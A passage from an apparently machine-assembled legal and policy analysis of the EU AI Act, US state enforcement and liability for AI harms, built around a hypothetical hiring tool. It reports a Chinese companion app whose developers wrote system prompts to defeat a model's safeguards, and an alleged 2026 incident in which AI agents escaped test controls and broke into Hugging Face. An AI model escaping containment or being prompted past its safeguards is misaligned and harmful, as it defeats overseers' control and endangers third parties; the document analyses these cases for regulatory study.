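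Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. The better reading seems to be that the Act still applies if a developer loses control of a model during a laboratory test, though the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word. The developer could argue that the exclusion covers the test because it was meant to stay in the laboratory. But some duties begin before release, including the duty to notify the Commission of a very large training run, and the exclusion doesn't obviously cover a model that was already on sale. It would also be odd for the Act to stop applying when a developer loses control, since it lists loss of control among its systemic risks.

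### The timetable

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026. The final regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Date | What applies | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First banned practices | National authorities or the AI Office, depending on the system |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | AI Office, but without fines for the first year |
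| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; most transparency rules for systems | AI Office for models; national authorities for most systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of content from older systems | National authorities or the AI Office |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 | AI Office |
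| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit | Mostly national authorities |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | National authorities |

For the next year, the AI Office can ask the hiring tool's developer how it prevents its model from helping with a biological weapon, but no authority can use the Act to make the retailer give its recruiters enough time to check the rankings. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but neither requires the vendor to write instructions explaining the tool's accuracy.

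Supervising developers first is practical because there are few of them, they already have a Code of Practice, and vendors will need the developers' documentation before they can assess their own systems. But unfair treatment in hiring often appears only when somebody uses the tool, and authorities will supervise use last.

The high-risk rules won't cover every hiring tool in December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, they apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the vendor lawfully sells its tool to even one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without meeting the new requirements, and the retailer's duties as a deployer don't start either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

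This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave their products unchanged, but few can do so for long if the product depends on another company's model. When the developer retires the old version, the vendor has to switch to a new one, which may count as a significant change. A vendor that runs an openly available model on its own servers can avoid switching for much longer.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

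The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into steps that an engineer can follow. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement. Without a standard, the vendor has to decide for itself how accurate a ranking of shop assistants must be, and can't be sure that an authority will agree.

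The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for these documents in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second one that August. One standard appeared in October 2026. It covers how providers manage quality, so it helps the vendor organise its work but doesn't specify how to test the tool for bias. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

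Legislators also blamed the postponement on the slow creation of national authorities, and argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The European Parliament presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the law's main provisions. It voted for the Omnibus by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing the demands by 16 months leaves companies with the same burden later. Someone who thinks the demands are right could also object to the delay, because applicants wait longer for protection.

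The legislators had a good case for some delay. If the rules had started in August 2026, the vendor would have paid for a conformity assessment without knowing what compliance required, and in some countries no authority could have told it. But extra time helps only if the missing work gets done. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission originally proposed to link the start date to the readiness of the standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier, but the rules will start even if the standards are late again. With one standard published and about a year left, Raposo's description fits so far.

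### Missing authorities and a small AI Office

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27. As of mid-June, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, 12 had made partial progress and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law.

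The gaps already matter, because the banned practices and the transparency rules apply now. If the retailer installed cameras that read its workers' emotions, it would be breaking the law in every member state, but some states might have no authority with the power to fine it under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement depends on national authorities being properly designated and adequately resourced.

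The AI Office is small for its task. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff. The two teams closest to enforcement had 72 people, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A Pour Demain report, which Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all the new employees joined those two teams, the teams would have only 110 people, and the Omnibus has just given the office many systems to supervise as well.

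The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it can make companies that break the rules for AI systems pay the full cost of the investigation. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI recommends concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models and using the new powers early. That is probably the best way for a small staff to address catastrophic risks, but it would leave little time for a complaint about a developer's own hiring tool, and no national authority could take over that complaint.

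### The United States: more enforcers, smaller fines

The United States has no single agency equivalent to the AI Office. State attorneys general enforce most of the new AI laws, while older agencies apply the laws on employment, credit, medicine and consumer protection to whatever technology a company uses.

In California, the attorney general can sue a frontier developer that violates SB 53, and the state's emergency services office receives the incident reports. Other agencies supervise the retailer's use of a hiring tool, chiefly the Civil Rights Department for discrimination and the California Privacy Protection Agency for the rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the attorney general enforces the duties of both the vendor and the retailer, which should make it easier to tell which is at fault.

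American penalties for frontier developers are much lower than European ones. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.01 per cent of it to a $1 million fine, so publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, including in how companies use AI. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC had accused it of failing to prevent false matches that led staff to treat innocent customers as shoplifters. The agency could act without an AI-specific law and without deciding whether the fault lay in a model or a system.

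Such enforcement depends heavily on who runs the agency. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency for employment discrimination, helped create the four-fifths rule. But in 2025 it told its staff to close complaints based only on the unequal effects of a neutral practice, such as a hiring tool that unintentionally disadvantages women. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can apply their own laws.

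The federal government has no comparable power over frontier models. It relies on the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord and on testing agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one or just override them (pre-emption), but it had done neither by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

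President Trump then tried to restrain the states with an executive order, signed in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers burdensome, and called for legislation to override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Courts can block state laws that conflict with federal law or the Constitution, but they do so case by case.

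New York, Colorado and Illinois all completed AI laws after the order. Developers and retailers therefore still have to follow the state laws that apply to them, and postponing compliance in the hope that Congress will pre-empt those laws would be risky. State rules are less secure than the EU's, though, because a single act of Congress could remove the rules for developers, for users or for both.

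## Who answers when harm occurs

A fine under the AI Act goes to the public budget, so it doesn't compensate an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. To be compensated, the applicant normally has to bring a claim under liability law, which determines who pays for damage. The Act leaves liability almost entirely to other legislation.

A regulator checks whether a company did what its role requires, even if nobody was harmed. For example, the AI Office can fine a developer that never publishes its training summary. A court hearing a compensation claim asks whether the claimant suffered damage that the law recognises and whether the defendant is responsible for it. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on old job applications may therefore owe compensation to mothers if the fine-tuning teaches the model to mark them down, even though the vendor normally has none of a model provider's duties.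 The retailer has no high-risk duties until December 2027, but discrimination law already applies to everyone it rejects.

### Defective products

Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain damage even if it took all reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in late 2024, imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Hacker and Holweg point out that the revised directive expressly covers software, including AI systems and models.

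The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

It covers only death and personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of consumers' data. Discrimination, defamation and lost income don't count by themselves, so the rejected applicant has no claim under it.

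One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a maintenance assistant that endangers people by retrieving outdated instructions. Suppose the vendor also sells such a tool to the retailer, and a warehouse worker injures a hand in a baling machine after following its instructions. If the vendor supplied an old manual, the worker can claim against the vendor as the manufacturer of a defective product. If the manual was correct but the model garbled it, the worker can also argue that the model was a defective component, which would make its developer liable too. The vendor and the developer would then each owe the worker the full amount, and they would have to divide the cost between themselves. If the retailer's own staff forgot to upload the new manual, the product may not have been defective, and the worker would have to rely on the law on employers' duties.

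The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the vendor had built the assistant on such a model, the worker could still hold the vendor liable for the whole product, but not the people who released the model.

The revision also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the AI Act could help the claimant. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

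A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer itself. It can avoid liability if the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act should determine which modifications are substantial, so that every new provider under the Act would automatically be a new manufacturer under the directive. They reason that the directive refers to product safety rules, and the Act has the most specific ones for AI.

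This would spare companies from applying two different tests, but it works better for systems than for models. The Act defines "substantial modification" only for systems, and the one-third compute test for models comes from non-binding guidelines. Where safety rules set no threshold, the directive treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and makes the product more dangerous. A company that removed Llama 3's safety training with a few minutes of fine-tuning and sold the result could meet that test. It would then be liable as a manufacturer without having a model provider's duties.

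### Negligence and the withdrawn directive

For other kinds of damage, claimants depend mainly on national law. They must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to consult the AI Act when deciding what reasonable care requires, possibly even for uses outside the high-risk list.

Some countries, including Germany, also let people claim compensation when a company breaks a law that protects individuals. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act is clearly such a law. That seems right for the rule that recruiters must have the authority to overrule a hiring tool, because this rule protects applicants directly. Their view is less convincing for a developer's duty to keep technical documents for the AI Office.

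*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that in negligence law only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. This is its reply to companies that might argue nobody could have predicted what their AI would do. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, can foresee that a model trained on past hiring decisions may repeat past prejudice, even if it can't know which applicants the tool will misjudge.

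A warning can also create a duty to act. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions its search engine generated automatically, once the company knew about them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to language models. If so, the retailer strengthens future claims against the vendor by telling it that the tool marks down people with career gaps, because the vendor can no longer claim it didn't know.

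In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to show fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg suspect the withdrawal was a hasty attempt to simplify AI regulation.

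The withdrawal means that two people harmed by the same model can face very different tasks in court. The worker with the injured hand benefits from the new presumptions on defective products, but someone a chatbot falsely calls a criminal must rely on national law, which may offer no such help.

### Discrimination and contract

Discrimination law suits the hiring tool better. Under EU law, an employer can discriminate unintentionally by using a neutral-looking criterion that puts women, for example, at a particular disadvantage. The employer then has to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A claimant only has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it.

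Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who makes a significant causal contribution to discrimination is liable for all the damage, even if they were not at fault. That would include a vendor, and perhaps a developer. But national laws often direct compensation claims at the employer, here the retailer, so it is the safer party to sue.

Contracts between the companies matter mainly after the applicant has won a claim. A limit on liability in the vendor's contract binds the retailer, which agreed to it, but not the applicant, who has probably never seen it. The companies can therefore use contracts to decide which of them finally pays, but not to take away the applicant's claim.

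### When courts blame the app or the company using it

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Its developers connected it to a foreign company's language model in 2023 and wrote system prompts to overcome the model's moral limits. They also promoted popular characters through rankings and rewarded the users who created them. By the time police intervened in 2024, the app had more than 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to the Yangtse Evening Post. Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29 per cent) as obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the 150.

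In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two people of making obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed, and at a hearing in January 2026, the higher court adjourned to consider whether it needed experts to explain the technology. In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, it changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material but kept the sentences, the Beijing News reported, citing the defendants' families.

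Lawyers disagreed over the charge from the start. Prosecutors charged the developers with disseminating obscene material, but the first court convicted them of making it, largely because of the system prompts. This matters to anyone who builds on another company's model, because a conviction for making the material treats the builder as a source of it, not just a channel.

A court in Yuyao, another city in eastern China, reached a similar result in a case that Legal Daily reported in November 2026. Six people had used system prompts and preset characters to turn a general model into a service for obscene chats and images. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It sentenced them to prison terms ranging from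 three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

The first AlienChat judgment could not establish whether the underlying model was at fault, because the foreign company behind the model was not on trial. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as placing the fault with the system's developer and not with the model. The two cases do show that a company can be responsible for a model's output without changing its weights. But both involved deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, so they offer little guidance on a vendor whose prompt produces unfair rankings by accident. They were also criminal cases, and claims for compensation follow different rules.

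In a much smaller case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. After a death in the family, a passenger, Jake Moffatt, had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly indicated that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$800. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

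The same reasoning would apply if the retailer's recruitment chatbot told an applicant that a vacancy closed on Friday when it closed on Wednesday. The retailer couldn't tell the applicant to complain to the chatbot's supplier instead. But the tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't settle whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

### When the vendor or the developer is the target

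*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest real case to the hiring tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after many employers that used its products rejected him. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed with the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. US discrimination laws apply to employers' agents as well as employers, so a vendor could be liable alongside its customers.

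In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law even when both the applicant and the job were outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin let another claim proceed, which alleges that gaps in employment history can act as a proxy for disability or illness. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology assesses only qualifications.

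More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the lawsuit. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer switched on and configured the features separately. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

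Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the disputed features and almost 500 that did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most job applications fail anyway. It would be more useful to compare the two groups' rejection rates. The argument about configuration is stronger, because the same product could treat applicants differently at two companies.

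No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings establish only that the plaintiffs may try to prove it, and that a vendor can't get such a case dismissed at the outset just by arguing that its customers are responsible.

California has sued a model developer, OpenAI, over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the company's AI agents broke into the platform over two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also includes OpenAI's admission to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California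 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. It also said the attack had not affected customer data or its services. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

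California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither was written for AI, so a developer can be sued over its testing whether or not it broke SB 53. The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order the return of improperly obtained money, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, and far more if it counted every misled customer.

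The case is at its earliest stage, and the court has made no findings on the allegations. Because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test, even a complete victory for California wouldn't settle how far a developer should be liable for what a customer does with a released model.

### A rejected applicant's claim

Suppose a woman in an EU country applies to be an assistant manager at one of the retailer's shops after three years at home with a child. The tool ranks her 212th of 300, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. She could consider claims against three companies.

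| Defendant | Most likely basis | What she has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Discrimination law | Facts suggesting that the selection put women at a disadvantage | Getting the shortlisting figures |
| Vendor | Discrimination law or negligence | That the tool contributed to her rejection and, for negligence, that the vendor was careless | National law may let her sue only the employer for discrimination |
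| Developer | Negligence | That a flaw in the model affected her ranking and that reasonable care would have prevented it | She can't examine the model |

She should start with the retailer. If she can show that the tool shortlisted 20 per cent of men but 12 per cent of women for similar jobs, a court may well require the retailer to justify the difference. The retailer could argue that recent experience matters for managers, but it would have to show why three years at home should outweigh everything else in an application. It couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the vendor designed the scoring.

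Her main difficulty will be getting the figures. The AI Act's right to an explanation will help her understand her own rejection, but it won't give her other applicants' results. The retailer will have the evidence she needs if it was careful enough to compare its shortlisting rates by sex, but otherwise it may have none. That gives companies a bad reason to avoid testing, although a retailer without any tests would also struggle to rebut her case.

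Even if she wins, she may receive little, because she might not have got the job under a fair ranking. Few people would sue a large company for a few thousand euros, which helps explain why the group claims in *Mobley* matter so much to both sides. In California, she could also try to sue the vendor, arguing that it acted as the retailer's agent. If she had taken the three years off because of illness, she could also bring the disability claim that Lin allowed to proceed.

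Suppose a court orders the retailer to pay her €15,000, and the case costs it another €10,000. The retailer asks the vendor for the full €25,000, but their contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, which are €12,000. The retailer therefore bears at least €13,000. The vendor asks the developer to cover the other €12,000, but the developer's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so the vendor has to bear that amount itself. The developer pays nothing, even if its model partly caused the harm.

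Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility according to what caused the harm. The developer should be liable if the original model produces the harmful result in a statistically significant number of cases. If it doesn't, only the company that modified the model should be liable. If both contributed, a claimant should be able to recover the full amount from either.

The companies could apply this test to 1,000 old applications. Suppose the fine-tuned tool shortlists 20 per cent of people with unbroken careers but only 10 per cent of those with career gaps. The companies then run the same applications through the original model with the same instructions. If it shortlists 20 per cent of people with unbroken careers and 19.5 per cent of those with gaps, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. If it shortlists only 13 per cent of those with gaps, the original model probably contributed too.

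The answer may not help the retailer, because the vendor fine-tuned the model on the retailer's own hiring decisions and could reply that the retailer's recruiters had supplied the prejudice. The test also requires somebody to have kept the original model. If the vendor used it through an API, the developer may have retired that version by the time the case comes to court.

### Should developers pay more?

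Developers control their models and know the models' weaknesses. This justifies many of their regulatory duties, and it is also a reason to make them pay for damage. Another reason is that they have more money. A vendor with a turnover of €5 million might go bankrupt after one large judgment and leave the victims unpaid, whereas a frontier developer could pay it and spread the cost across all its customers.

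*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know the risks it is supposed to manage. Its suppliers may keep them confidential, may not have noticed them, or may each have supplied a part that is safe until somebody combines it with the others. Making the company bear the whole cost would then punish it for something it could neither know about nor control.

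The reply is that a general-purpose model is a tool with many lawful uses, and its users choose the context. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about regulation. The Yuyao court reasoned similarly when it said that a general model with built-in safety filters is not in itself a criminal tool. If developers had to pay for every customer's misuse, they might forbid hiring uses or stop releasing open models. The retailer would also have less reason to check the rankings.

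Hacker and Holweg broadly accept this reply, but make an exception where a developer fails to give adequate instructions or to warn about known limitations. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would hold the user mainly responsible, and the other parties responsible in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. They propose this for regulation, but it would also be a sensible guide for liability. A developer would pay if its model marked applicants down for career gaps in many vendors' products, or if the developer had known of the problem and not disclosed it. The retailer would pay for harm caused by a cut-off score it chose itself.

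Sharing the cost in this way depends on evidence that the developer largely controls, including test results and old versions of its models. EU courts can order a company to disclose such evidence in claims over defective products. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given courts a similar power over high-risk systems in negligence claims for other kinds of harm. Without the directive, a vendor or applicant who suspects that the model caused the harm may be unable to prove the developer's share, and the companies closest to the applicant will tend to pay it.

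## Where the division between model and system breaks down

A hiring tool that only reads applications and produces scores fits the division of duties fairly well. If the scores are unfair, somebody with the right evidence can work out whether the model, the vendor's changes or the retailer's cut-off made them unfair. The division works less well when software around a model gives it abilities that its developer never tested, when a tool acts without waiting for a person, or when a developer uses its own model.

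### Capability added outside the model

Rules for developers are based on the assumption that pre-release tests show roughly what people will be able to do with a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is weakening because more of AI's progress now comes from "non-model gains", which don't depend on a better base model.

An inference gain comes from spending more computing power on each answer, such as by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open model that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that repeatedly combines its own attempts. A model with four billion parameters would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's upper compute threshold, so a small model can improve a great deal this way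 and remain far below the threshold.

A systems gain comes from the tools and software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, although it changes the weights, so they draw the line between model and system differently from Sun and colleagues.

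An asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have. For example, a government could make a model much better at cyberattacks by connecting it to a secret list of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training compute would have. They acknowledge that the gain from secret assets is very hard to estimate, because so few people have access to them.

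Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the same model can produce very different results depending on the software around it. They argue that no role in the AI Act clearly fits the company that builds that software. If the company sells a finished product, it is a system provider, but that role carries few duties unless the product is high-risk or subject to the transparency rules.

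### Why tests before release miss these gains

Suppose a model solves a hard programming task in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98^10), so the model will probably appear unable to do the task. A customer who pays for 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance. The customer also needs to recognise the right answer, which is often easy in programming because they can run the code.

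Developers try to anticipate better tools. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU's Code of Practice requires them to test their most advanced models as part of larger systems. But thousands of outside companies experiment with a model after its release, which costs far less than training a new one. Once one of them publishes a successful design, others can copy it. A developer also can't test its model with classified data it isn't allowed to see.

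Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a person could get out of the model with a given budget and amount of time, rather than search for the absolute limit of its abilities. They also suggest repeating the assessment when new techniques appear. Setting a budget and time limit makes testing more manageable, since a developer can simulate an attacker who has $10,000 and a month, although it still can't test techniques that nobody has invented yet.

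Models that keep learning after release would make the problem worse. If the weights in the hiring tool changed every week, the developer's test results would soon describe a model that no longer existed.

### Is the base model still the main constraint?

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that better tools can't do much for a weak model. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so regulators might still control most of the danger by controlling those models. Goemans and colleagues reply that the abilities available to everyone are rising, and that more people can do harmful things with an ordinary model even if the most dangerous uses still require a frontier one. They want to add to the rules for models rather than replace them.

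If the base model still sets the upper limit, a small regulator should spend most of its time on frontier models. But the rules for those models don't cover a cheaper model that becomes dangerous a year after its release, so someone also needs to watch for that.

Critics could also object that the alternatives are premature. Rules for companies can turn into box-ticking, there are too many system providers to supervise, and monitoring cloud services raises serious legal and technical problems. Goemans and colleagues accept these difficulties, but think it would be riskier to wait until the current approach has clearly failed. Their argument is a good reason to fund research and trials now, but it doesn't show that any of the alternatives is ready to become law.

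Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind. Google could benefit if some responsibility moved from model developers to the companies that build on their models, but it also sells cloud services, which one of the proposals would burden.

### When the hiring tool becomes an agent

Suppose the vendor upgrades the hiring tool so that it can email applicants, book interviews in the retailer's calendar and ask another company's AI agent to check references. The tool is now an agent too. The European Commission notes that the law doesn't define "AI agent", but says an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. The existing roles therefore still apply, although each company now controls only some of what the tool does.

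| New power | Who grants or limits it | Who can stop it | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing applicants | The retailer connects the mailbox; the vendor decides whether the tool can require a recruiter's approval | The retailer or the vendor | Messages that applicants have read |
| Using the retailer's calendar and accounts | The retailer's IT staff | The retailer, by closing the tool's account | Interviews that people have already missed |
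| Calling another company's agent | The vendor decides which agents the tool may call; the other company sets its own agent's permissions | The retailer or vendor can stop the tool, but not the other agent | Personal data that the other company has received |

The developer could cut off the vendor's access to the model, but that would stop the tool for every customer. If the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer can't cut off its access.

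Reed and colleagues distinguish between setting a goal and choosing how to reach it. The retailer sets the goal when it tells the tool to fill a vacancy by Friday. The tool chooses the method, and it might ask applicants' current employers for references because that is quick, even though the applicants haven't told those employers they are leaving. Reed and colleagues conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough, and that the user needs technical limits on what the agent can do. The retailer could let the tool draft rejections but not send them, and let it contact only the references an applicant has approved.

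The vendor can still meet some of its duties as a system provider with the new tool, such as keeping logs, describing known weaknesses and protecting the tool against instructions hidden in CVs. Accuracy is harder to establish. The vendor can compare a ranking with recruiters' judgements, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many of an agent's tasks have no agreed right answer.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them "in a safe state". Suppose the tool mistakenly starts rejecting all 280 applicants below the top 20, and a recruiter stops it after 140 emails. The tool has stopped, but 140 people believe they have been rejected, and some may accept another offer before the retailer can correct the mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues add that automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it.

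They also argue that the Act makes providers design oversight measures without clearly requiring deployers to use them. This may be too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow the instructions for use, and the provider can include the oversight procedure in those instructions.

If the retailer buys a general office agent instead, it may be less clear who has the provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues cite draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertised its agent as able to do any office job would find it hard to argue that it had excluded recruitment.

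The companies that supply an agent's tools, such as the calendar or the email service, are usually neither model providers nor system providers. The Act applies to them mainly through the written agreement that the provider of a high-risk system must make with its suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts can secure enough information and technical help. If an agent can choose new tools as it works, it may also pick a supplier with which the provider has no agreement. The provider can prevent this by limiting the agent to an approved list of tools, but the agent then loses some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

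A customer may also learn little from good results in a provider's tests. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude found suitable products but lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in the same office. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. A retailer that relied on a provider's own trial of an agent could be misled in the same way, with job offers at stake rather than small sums.

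### Two views of how to regulate agents

Gardhouse and colleagues largely agree with Reed and colleagues about what is wrong. The company that uses an agent often lacks knowledge its suppliers have, while the suppliers don't know how the company will use the agent. Both groups also want closer monitoring of running agents, because a report written before release can't cover what an agent later does with a customer's accounts.

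They disagree more about the solution. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act focuses too much on separate models and systems, whose risks companies are supposed to identify in advance. They want governance to focus more on an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, and to draw on contract law, liability law and financial regulation. They also want the AI Office to have more staff and expertise, and suggest that it or another central body pool the information companies already report.

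Reed and colleagues start with the companies that use AI, and compare the Act with British rules on finance, data protection and online platforms. They would keep these companies primarily responsible but also give regulators power over their suppliers. British financial regulators already require banks to obtain cooperation and access from their outsourcing suppliers, so suppliers now offer banks special contract terms. Since 2025, the UK Treasury has also been able to designate a supplier as critical, and so place it under direct supervision, if its failure could threaten the financial system.

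Reed and colleagues propose that an agent's decisions should be at least as good as a person's would be in the same situation. This is more practical than waiting for an accuracy measure for every task. Experienced recruiters could review the hiring tool's emails and bookings much as they would a colleague's. But the standard also needs to account for scale, because an agent that mishandles 280 applications in a minute does more damage than a person who mishandles one.

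Reed and colleagues offer more to a company that has to act now, because a retailer can restrict permissions and negotiate contracts without any change in the law. But a small retailer has much less bargaining power than a bank backed by a financial regulator, so the public monitoring that Gardhouse and colleagues want would matter more for small retailers.

### Developers that use their own models

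*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Apollo is particularly concerned about developers that use AI to do AI research. A model used this way may affect the next generation of models before any customer or outside regulator has seen it.

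The AI Act's duties for model providers generally begin when a company places a model on the market, so purely internal use is a difficult case. Recital 97 partly addresses this case. If a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the EU.

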